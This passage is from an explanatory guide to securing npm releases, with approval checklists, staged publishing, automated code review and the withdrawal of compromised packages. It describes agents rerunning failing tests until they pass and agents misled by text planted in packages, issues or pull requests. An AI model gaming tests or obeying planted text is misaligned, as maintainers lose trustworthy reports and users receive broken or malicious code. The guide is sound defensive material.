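The approver also needs to know that the tests were run on the file awaiting approval. OpenClaw packs the official plugins it intends to publish, tests those files, records their identity and publishes the same bytes. Under its May instructions, the publishing job must also reuse the main package file from an earlier successful run. According to OpenClaw's earlier release page, the publishing workflow checks the file's digest, and an exception to one of the release rules does not skip the human approval.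 The current workflow also verifies the signature on the release tag before it fetches any code.

The sample workflow for lantern-csv does not yet meet this standard because it runs the tests in the project folder before creating the package file. If the package is missing a needed file, the tests will still pass and users will get a broken version. A further job could install the finished package file in an empty folder and run the tests against it there. The publish job would then wait for both that job and the build. The build job can also print the file's SHA-512 digest, which the approver can compare with the staged file's digest to detect a substitution between jobs.

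A matching digest shows only that nobody changed the file after the build. If a malicious dependency altered the file during the build, the digests will still match.

### The approver's checklist

Before any technical check, the approver should confirm that someone on the project asked for this version. The operator attestation shows this for stable releases. The remaining checks compare the staged version with the last good one.

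| Check | How to do it | What it could have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from the last version | Unpack both packages and compare the folders | The two files added to keyv 6.0.0; the malicious line in the GHAPPIER release |
| New installation scripts | Look for preinstall, install and postinstall in package.json | The script added to Cline 2.3.0 |
| Changed dependencies | Compare the dependency lists in both packages, and the lock file in both commits | A package that nobody on the project chose |
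| Changed workflow | List the commits that touched .github/workflows since the last release | The new trigger in the GHAPPIER attack |
| Matching attestation | Compare its version, tag and commit with the staged version and the run that built it | An agent that released a later commit |

The approver should compare the folders with a program that only reads files, such as diff, because installing the staged package could run a malicious script on the machine used for approvals. Compressed files are hard to read, and a one-line change in a large file is easy to miss. If a build output has changed but none of its sources have, the approver should reject the version until someone can explain why.

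An agent can prepare the comparison and may well point out oddities that a tired person would miss. But a hijacked agent can leave things out, and the package itself may contain text written to mislead the agent. The approver should therefore run the comparison and open package.json themselves, and treat the agent's summary as extra help.

npm's scan does not replace any of these checks. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* describes how four packages got through it with a worm payload identical to one from a wave of attacks in May. The scan holds each package for five to 15 minutes, and the payload's fingerprint had been public for months. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, which found the packages, pointed out that matching a known file is the easiest thing a scanner can do. An approve button that has just become active means that the scan has finished, and approvers should read no more into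 it than that.

### Reviewing well when asked often

Frequent requests make people careless. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, testers who had answered many prompts refused fewer dangerous commands. Those prompts came one after another in a single session, and each took seconds to answer. A weekly release approval with a checklist should get more attention, but the test did not measure how much more.

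Release approvers also almost never see a bad version. At four stable releases a month, a lantern-csv maintainer might approve hundreds of good versions before a malicious one appears, and each good one makes skipping the checks feel safer. By contrast, a participant in the *Pre-Pep* discussion who scans PyPI uploads gets about 200 alerts a day and reports five to ten of them as malicious.

Batch approval could make the problem worse. npm is gradually introducing a feature that lets a maintainer approve up to 100 staged packages with a single 2FA challenge. The confirmation page lists names and versions, and the selection page adds tags, publishers and checksums, but a maintainer has to open each package to see what changed. Batch approval is useful for packages that release together, but it is also when a maintainer is most likely to approve a bad package along with the good ones. The May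 attack on TanStack involved 42 packages, and a list of their familiar names would have looked like an ordinary release.

Approving several releases in advance reduces the number of requests, but the operator cannot inspect files that do not exist yet. OpenClaw's older instructions allowed an operator to authorise up to four beta attempts at once, after which the agent had to stop and report. The limit on attempts was sensible, but the release managers' approval of each publishing job had to make up for the operator not having seen the files.

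Twice a year, one of the lantern-csv maintainers could stage a version with a harmless fault, such as an unexplained text file or an attestation for the wrong commit, to see whether the approver rejects it. They should use a beta, because the version will be published if the approver misses the fault. npm's versions page now shows maintainers which versions they approved and rejected, so they can also check for a year without any rejections. That may mean that the releases were fine, or that nobody was looking closely.

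### Would staging have stopped GHAPPIER and Cline?

Staging would probably have stopped GHAPPIER, in which the attacker published through the project's real workflow. If npm had allowed that workflow only to stage releases, the malicious version would have waited in the queue until someone approved it. An alert about the changed workflow, by contrast, helps only if a maintainer reacts in time.

How well an approval step worked would have depended largely on where the maintainer kept the second factor. According to Infosecurity Magazine, CloudSEK could not establish how the attacker gained access but suspected an infected developer machine. If that machine had also held one-time codes, the attacker might have been able to log in to npm and approve the version. If the maintainer had used a security key or a separate phone, the attacker would have had to trick them into approving it. A sole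 maintainer would probably wonder about a version they had not started, but in a larger team, each person might assume a colleague had started it.

The Cline attack happened in February, three months before staging became generally available. Staging alone would not have prevented it, because the thief had an npm token that could publish directly and bypass the staging queue. Cline would also have needed the package setting that disallows tokens. With that setting, npm would have refused the upload, and revoking the wrong token would have mattered much less.

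In January 2027, npm plans to close this route for everyone by ending direct publishing with tokens that skip 2FA. Projects that cannot use trusted publishing can use stage-only tokens instead, but GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that these keep their other write permissions. A thief with a stage-only token could not have released Cline 2.3.0, but could still have moved "latest" to an old, vulnerable version or marked good versions as deprecated. Stage-only tokens therefore need the same protection as any other token that can change a package.

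Staging seems more likely to slow the Shai-Hulud worms than to stop them. Adnan Khan, who found the path to Cline's tokens, predicted that it would stop them and urged everyone who publishes on npm to turn it on, but a Reddit commenter quoted by InfoQ called it "a reduction in spread rate", not a cure. Staging is optional, so a worm that steals credentials from one project can still spread through any other project that publishes directly. Even after January, a trusted publishing configuration that permits direct publishing will keep working without a person's approval.

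## Running frequent releases under these controls and withdrawing a bad one

Lantern-csv publishes 20 versions a month, about one every working day. Under the controls described so far, each one waits in npm's queue until a maintainer approves it, and release automation has long aimed to remove that kind of wait. The maintainers have to decide how much of a person's time each release should take, and what the release agent may do on its own when a step fails.

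### Where release tools stop and wait

Many JavaScript projects automate their releases with semantic-release, Changesets or release-please. Of these, semantic-release needs the least human involvement. It runs after every push to the main branch and works out the next version from the commit messages since the last release. A message beginning with "fix:" produces a patch version, and one beginning with "feat:" produces a minor version. The tool then creates the version tag, uploads the package and comments on the issues the release resolves.

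The upload would fail under lantern-csv's npm settings, which let the workflow stage packages but not publish them. If the maintainers switch to the staging command, the run succeeds, but its later steps happen too early, and people who reported a bug are told the fix is out while the package is still in the staging queue. If the maintainer then rejects version 3.3.0, its tag remains and semantic-release bases the next version on it, so the next fix becomes 3.3.1 and its release notes omit everything new in 3.3.0.

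Changesets asks contributors to add a small file to each pull request, naming the packages it affects and the size of the change. A job gathers these files into one pull request that updates the version numbers and changelogs, and merging it starts publication. release-please, from Google, builds a similar pull request from commit messages. When a maintainer merges it, release-please creates the tag and a GitHub release. It leaves the upload to another workflow, so it needs the least change to work with staging.

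Each tool normally creates the version tag itself. This conflicts with lantern-csv's rule that only maintainers may create version tags, and with its practice of keeping the operator attestation in the tag's signed message. The maintainers could exempt the tool from the rule, but then anyone who controlled the tool's token could start a release. It is safer to let the tool do the counting and writing and have a maintainer create the tag.

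| Tool | What starts a release by default | How lantern-csv could use it |
|---|---|---|
| semantic-release | Any push to main with a qualifying commit message | Run it in its trial mode, which proposes a version and notes but publishes nothing |
| Changesets | Merging the version pull request | Keep the pull request, and leave out the publishing command |
| release-please | Merging the release pull request | Keep the pull request, and turn off the tag and GitHub release |

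The announcement also has to wait for approval, so the GitHub release should stay a draft until then, as it does in the nuqs workflow. Once npm ends direct publishing with tokens that skip 2FA, automatic releases that use those tokens will also have to wait in the queue for approval.

### Many packages in one repository

Suppose lantern-csv grows into 12 packages that share a repository and a version number. A one-line fix then produces 12 new versions. At 10 minutes per package, the four stable releases a month would take 480 minutes to review. Most of those packages will differ from the previous release only in the version number, and a program that compares the files can find the ones with other changes. If three packages have other changes and the remaining nine need a minute each, review takes 39 minutes per release and 156 minutes a month.

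Maintainers also have to approve packages in dependency order. If the command-line package requires version 3.3.0 of the core package and a maintainer approves the command-line package first, anyone who installs it before the core is approved will get an error. A maintainer who rejects the core has to reject the packages that depend on it too. Each of the 12 packages also has its own publishing settings, and an attacker needs only one that somebody forgot to tighten.

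### What review costs in time

For the single package, assume that a careful review takes 10 minutes.

| Policy | Minutes a month | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 20 releases | 200 | 40 |
| Review stable releases in full and spend 3 minutes on each beta | 88 | 17.6 |
| Review only the 4 stable releases | 40 | 8 |

Reviewing only stable releases saves 160 minutes a month, or 32 hours a year. The real saving is probably smaller, because a maintainer who skips four betas has to review all their changes at once in the stable release, which may take more than 10 minutes. A maintainer who has reviewed every beta will also find little new in the stable release.

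A bad beta could still do harm, even though only the volunteers would install it. People who test beta versions of a developers' library are often developers with publish credentials of their own, and a worm could spread from a handful of them. They are also looking for ordinary bugs, so they are unlikely to notice a script that quietly copies their passwords.

As a rough comparison, if cleaning up after a malicious beta took each of the three maintainers two working days, the total would be 48 hours, as much as they save in 18 months by skipping beta reviews. Skipping them would save the maintainers time overall if the reviews would have caught, on average, fewer than one bad beta every 18 months. That seems likely for a small library, but the comparison leaves out everything the testers would lose.

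Whether lantern-csv should review each beta before publishing it depends on whether anyone has already read the code. If a maintainer reads every change before merging it, publishing betas from a separate package without another review is a reasonable risk, since the remaining danger is a tampered build. If an agent can merge its own fixes, the beta review may be the only time a person looks at the changes. A three-minute review is a good compromise in most cases. The maintainer reads an automatic list of new files, installation scripts and changed dependencies, and opens the package only if something on the list is unexpected.

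Interruptions may bother the maintainers more than the time spent, so they could take turns checking the queue at a fixed time each day. Betas would then wait about half a day on average, which hardly matters to volunteers.

### When a test fails and the agent runs it again

A flaky test sometimes fails even when the code is correct, usually because of timing or a slow network. An agent told to finish a release has an incentive to rerun the test until it passes. But a real bug can also cause intermittent failures. If a bug makes a test fail in 80% of runs, the chance of at least one pass in three runs is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. In ten runs it is 89%.

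OpenClaw requires the release lead to decide whether each failed test is a blocker or a flake. The team may rerun a flake at most twice on the same commit, and someone must file an issue or a fix for it. The original failure stays in the record. A cancelled run still blocks the release, so an agent cannot get past a failing test by stopping it. No one may change the release tooling or restart the whole validation just to clear a flake.

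The limit of two reruns doesn't change the 49% in the example. It helps because a person has to look at the failure and name it, and the next person to see the same test fail can find the earlier record. Lantern-csv can enforce the limit in the job that checks the operator attestation, by querying GitHub for the number of test runs on that commit and refusing more than three. The job should count both separate runs and repeated attempts within one run, since an agent can start either.

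An agent can still do much of the work of sorting test failures. *mergedog* (ezyang, 2026) describes a small program for PyTorch, the machine learning library, that takes a pull request a reviewer has already approved and steers it through the tests. A language model judges whether each failure is spurious and repairs simple ones. The program stops when a person can give the merge command. That is a sensible place to stop, but the person should check the model's repairs, because the reviewer approved the code before the model made them.

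### A fix made after the attestation

The same problem arises in a release when the agent fixes something after the operator has signed. The fix creates a new commit, so the attestation no longer matches and lantern-csv's pipeline does not publish. The operator has to look at the new test results and sign again, even if the agent changed only one word.

In May, OpenClaw instructed its release agents to rerun all the preliminary checks if a fix was made after them. If npm had not yet published the version, the agent could delete the tag and recreate it on the fixed commit. Under its current, simpler policy, OpenClaw never replaces published versions or release tags, and a fix gets a new version. Lantern-csv should follow the simpler rule even for tags whose version never reached npm. There is no shortage of version numbers, and a tag that has pointed at two commits will confuse anyone who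 later tries to work out what happened.

Some fixes need no new commit. OpenClaw improves its published release notes without rebuilding the packages, and lantern-csv can do the same if it keeps its notes on GitHub rather than in the package.

Repeated fixes carry their own risk. Under the May instructions, an agent that found a fault in a published beta would fix it on the release branch, raise the beta number and publish again. An operator could authorise up to four attempts. Only the tests affected by a fix had to run again, unless the fix touched something broad such as installation. The complete set still had to run at least once before the stable release. An installation that took more than five minutes counted as a fault to investigate, and the full group of container tests had a 90-minute limit.

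A limit of four suits lantern-csv too, mainly for the approver's sake. Four betas in an evening take up to 40 minutes to review, and by the fourth the maintainer is tired and looking at a file that resembles the last three. The operator can set a lower limit, but the agent must not be able to raise it, so the limit belongs in the workflow, not in the agent's instructions.

### A publication that half succeeds

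If the connection drops before GitHub answers a release agent's request to start the publishing workflow, the workflow may or may not have started. Retrying, as an ordinary script would, could start a second publication alongside the first. OpenClaw forbids this: "An uncertain write never authorizes another dispatch." The agent may read the state of the release to find out what happened, but it cannot resume by itself once the tests or the publication may have begun.

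OpenClaw's read-only watcher can report success or that a person is needed, and it has a separate result for when the observation itself failed, such as when it ran out of time after 12 hours. If that case were reported as a failed release, an agent reading the result might publish again. When GitHub does not return the list of pending approvals, OpenClaw's checklist reports the status as unknown rather than assuming that nothing is waiting. If GitHub limits the number of requests, the watcher slows down and carries on.

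On npm, the agent cannot see the staging queue, so if an upload is interrupted, a maintainer has to sign in and check whether the file arrived. Changesets publishes any version it cannot find on the registry, which helps it complete a half-finished release. But staged versions are not public, so a copy of Changesets that checks only public versions will try to upload a staged version again. npm will probably refuse the duplicate, and the log will then show a failure even though the version is already staged.

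When a release includes several packages, the maintainer should approve none until all of them are in the queue and their digests match the build. OpenClaw warns that a published npm version does not mean its desktop and phone apps are ready, and under the May instructions it did not hold back the npm package for the Mac app's slower signing process. That works because the app is a separate download, but it would not work for packages that depend on each other.

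### An urgent security patch

Maintainers are most tempted to bypass every control and publish from a laptop when attackers are already exploiting a bug, such as one that lets a crafted file make lantern-csv run commands. Doing so would save little time. Once the fix is written, the tests might take 10 minutes, the attestation five, npm's malware scan five to 15 and the review 10, so the patch would be public within about 40 minutes. The project's own additions, the attestation and the review, account for only 15 of those minutes, and a fix written in a hurry needs review more than most changes do.

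The operator can safely relax some requirements for the patch. It can skip the beta stage and any slow tests unrelated to the fix, as long as the attestation lists the skipped tests as exceptions before the run starts. The patch should start from the last release tag and contain only the fix, so that nobody has to review a week of other changes from the main branch. If only one maintainer is awake, that person may both sign and approve the release, which npm allows, and a colleague can review it the next morning.

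OpenClaw stops publication if a dependency contains known malware, but it never delays a release for a known vulnerability in a dependency, which it fixes afterwards through the main branch. The distinction makes sense because the previous version usually has the same vulnerability, so holding back the new one protects nobody, whereas a malicious package would do new harm.

If no maintainer is available, the agent can prepare and stage the patch and draft a warning that tells users how to avoid the bug, but it should not be able to do more. An attacker could plant a demand for an emergency release in an issue, so only an operator should be able to declare an emergency, through a channel that strangers cannot write to.

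### Agents that approve other agents' changes

Reading the coding agent's work takes as long as reviewing the releases. If the agent produces 40 small fixes a month and each takes five minutes to read, that is another 200 minutes. A team can avoid some of this reading with Claude Ship, a product Anthropic launched on November 23, 2026. It lets Claude review pull requests, fix them and approve "the ones that a team's policy allows", according to *Introducing Claude Ship* (Anthropic, 2026).

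Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes the product's three parts. Code Review checks a pull request against the rest of the code and posts what it finds. PR Steward, still in beta, repairs failing tests and merge conflicts and responds to comments, but cannot approve or merge. Claude Approvals, also in beta, applies a policy that the team writes in plain language and keeps in a file on the default branch.

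With GitHub's auto-merge turned on and the right policy, a change can go from pull request to merged code without a person touching it, according to the documentation cited in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026). Anthropic recommends that most customers first run Approvals in observe-only mode, and warns that Ship may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. Approvals is available on the Team and Enterprise plans. A volunteer on any other paid plan can use the /ship command to have Claude review and repair their own pull requests, but GitHub's branch rules still determine whether those pull requests can merge.

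The evidence for the product comes from Anthropic's own experience. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, reports that from June to September the number of merged changes to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%. Claude writes about 90% of that code. A classifier sorts each change by risk, and a Japanese summary from @IT, *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, lists the risk levels.

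| Risk | Examples | People who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a switch | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes; caching, the automatic updater, system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need it | Two |

A second classifier can route a change to a person even when the level does not require one. The team aims for most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author.

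These results are good but need careful interpretation. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverted changes rose by 20%. The figures also cover the whole process, including tests, gradual release and human approval of riskier changes, so they do not show how well Claude's approvals would work alone. And a team reverts only the faults it notices, so a well-hidden malicious change would count as a success.

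The main objection is that similar models share blind spots. In the blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) points out that every automated reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude. In paddo's logs, a second model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 changes that Claude had already passed. One developer's logs are limited evidence, and another pass by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. The design is still a reason for concern because several agents look for bugs and others vote on each finding, so voting removes false alarms but cannot recover a bug that the first group missed. More rounds don't necessarily help either. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes one pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight.

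Using models from different companies should reduce the overlap. Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks* describes a system in which OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code each review low-risk changes in separate sandboxes. Both reviewers still read the same pull request, so an attacker can write text aimed at both.

Assembled began by automatically approving changes that touched only tests, which it considered the safest place to start. That is probably right for ordinary development, but in a project whose releases depend on test results, a change that weakens a test removes a safeguard from every later release. The keyv attacker also used an added test to make a malicious script look legitimate.

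Without a machine reviewer, code often goes unreviewed. According to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, half of developers say they don't check AI-generated code because it takes longer than reviewing a colleague's. A volunteer who would otherwise merge 40 fixes unread would be better off with Claude's review.

### When a merge starts a release

Anthropic can accept the risk of automatic merges partly because of the safeguards in its release process. The change usually goes out behind a switch that staff can turn off, Anthropic's employees use it first, and it reaches the "latest" channel before the stable one. A small JavaScript library has no such safeguards. Once someone installs lantern-csv 3.3.0, the code is on their machine, and reverting the commit does not remove it.

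If the project used semantic-release with its default settings, every merge of a "fix:" commit would publish a version. An agent allowed to approve merges could therefore publish, although no setting on npm would show it. Even a change to a comment would start a release if the agent that wrote it marked the commit "fix:", and that release would include everything else that had reached the main branch or changed in the build since the last one.

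Staging breaks this link, because a merge can then do no more than fill the queue. Lantern-csv could therefore let Claude approve some changes, provided that a maintainer still creates the version tag and approves the staged file. A suitable policy would be narrow:

> A pull request can skip human approval only if every changed file is in the docs folder. Changes to dependencies, tests, build scripts, workflows, agent instructions or this policy always need human approval.

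A model interprets that text, so GitHub should enforce the same boundary through code owners. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop*, a training course, advises teams to give every path a human owner, keep the owners' credentials away from agents, and cancel approvals when new commits arrive. Following this advice literally would stop Claude Approvals from merging anything alone. Lantern-csv can apply it to everything except the docs folder. If ten of the 40 monthly fixes are to documentation, this exception saves 50 minutes a month, and the worst result is a misleading help page.

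### Microsoft Agent Framework, November 2026

Even with these controls, a project should expect to withdraw a version some day, and a recent case shows why the order of the withdrawal steps matters. On November 17, 2026, someone uploaded two unauthorised versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, to PyPI. Microsoft confirmed on November 25 that both versions, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, contained code that steals credentials and were no longer on PyPI.

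TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that PyPI quarantined the first malicious version after 31 minutes. This did not remove the attacker's ability to publish, and two minutes later they uploaded a second version, which was available for about eight minutes. TechRadar estimated from normal traffic that about 150 downloads were affected, but counting both periods gives a figure closer to 190.

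The attacker put the malicious code in a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the code ran even if nobody used the package. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the code searched the environments of up to 300 other processes, copied credential files for npm, Git, Docker and other tools, and asked cloud services for new tokens. Version 1.26.2 also tried to get GitHub identity tokens. StepSecurity cautioned that nobody had confirmed that any service issued a token.

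Microsoft also took the project's source repository offline. Eight days after the attack, it apologised for the disruption but said the repository would stay closed until it could confidently determine that reopening was safe. It had no date for reopening. Closing a repository stops users from reading the source or reporting problems when they most need to, but it is still reasonable if the owner does not know how far the attacker got.

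### Withdrawing a version

Suppose a user reports that lantern-csv 3.3.0 contacts an unfamiliar server. The maintainers should treat it as malicious until they know better, and work through these steps:

1. Stop the workflow. A maintainer cancels any running release jobs, disables the release workflows, suspends the agents' GitHub App and rejects everything in npm's queue. The release agent should not do this, because the attacker may have come in through it.
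2. Revoke the credentials. A maintainer deletes every trusted publisher connection and npm token, checks the list of package maintainers for strangers, and tests each old token, as Cline failed to do. A publish credential that npm issued just before may work for a few more minutes, so someone should look at the list of versions again later.
3. Withdraw the version. A maintainer saves a copy of the package file, points "latest" back at the last good version, marks 3.3.0 as deprecated and asks npm to remove it.
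4. Tell users. The first notice should go out within the hour, even if it is incomplete.
5. Keep the evidence, and find out how the version got through.

With three maintainers, one can revoke credentials while another withdraws the version. A maintainer working alone should revoke first, unless moving the tag takes only a moment, because more uploads are possible while the credential still works.

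What "withdraw" means depends on the registry.

| Registry | What a maintainer can do at once | Who still gets the version |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Deprecate it, which adds a warning | Anyone whose lock file or version range selects it |
| PyPI | Yank it, so that installers normally skip it | Anyone who asks for that exact version |
| crates.io | Yank it, so that new projects cannot select it | Projects whose lock file already names it |

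Those measures suit a broken version, since they don't break projects that depend on it, but a malicious version has to be removed. npm lets a maintainer delete a version within 72 hours if no other public package depends on it, and after that only under narrow conditions, so maintainers of a popular package will need npm's staff to remove it. They should report the malicious version immediately instead of first trying to delete it themselves.

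Moving the "latest" tag does not protect everyone either, because some installers choose the highest version that fits a project's range. The lasting fix is to release a clean version with a higher number, 3.3.1, built from the last good commit. To publish it, the maintainers need a working trusted publisher connection, and they should create a new one only after comparing the release workflow with a copy they trust. They should not publish 3.3.1 by hand to save time, because it would lack provenance.

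### What to tell users and what to keep

The notice should give the affected version, the hours during which it was available, what the code did and what to do next. For lantern-csv the first notice might read:

> Version 3.3.0 of lantern-csv, available on December 1 from 14:05 to 15:20 UTC, contains code that steals passwords and tokens. If you installed it, disconnect the machine, rebuild it from a clean copy, and replace every credential it could reach. Version 3.2.1 is safe. We do not yet know how this happened.

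Telling users of a compromised release to update would not be enough. ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*, a Finnish report, says that Microsoft told those who had installed the bad versions of its Python package to rebuild their environments completely and replace all credentials within reach. StepSecurity advised isolating an affected machine before running Python or its installer again, since starting Python would run the malicious code. It also warned that replacing stored secrets does not cancel identity tokens that a service has already issued, so users also have to check which cloud services trust their pipelines.

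Publishing the notice as a security advisory on GitHub helps it reach people who never visit the project's page, because tools such as npm's audit command and Dependabot use GitHub's advisory database. An agent can draft the notice and look for projects that use the bad version. A maintainer should send the notice, since a false alarm under the project's name would also do damage.

Some evidence disappears quickly, because GitHub normally deletes workflow logs after 90 days and wipes its own machines after each job. The maintainers should save the workflow logs, the account's security log, the package file and its provenance, the operator attestation, the approval record and the agents' session records somewhere the agents and the suspect accounts cannot write. Nobody should delete the bad commit or move its tag, because the provenance refers to them.

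Before releases start again, the maintainers need to know which route the attacker used. If they can't find out, they should go through the whole route table, replacing each credential and checking each permission. That could easily take a small project a week, and during that time the maintainers should publish no lantern-csv release except the clean replacement.
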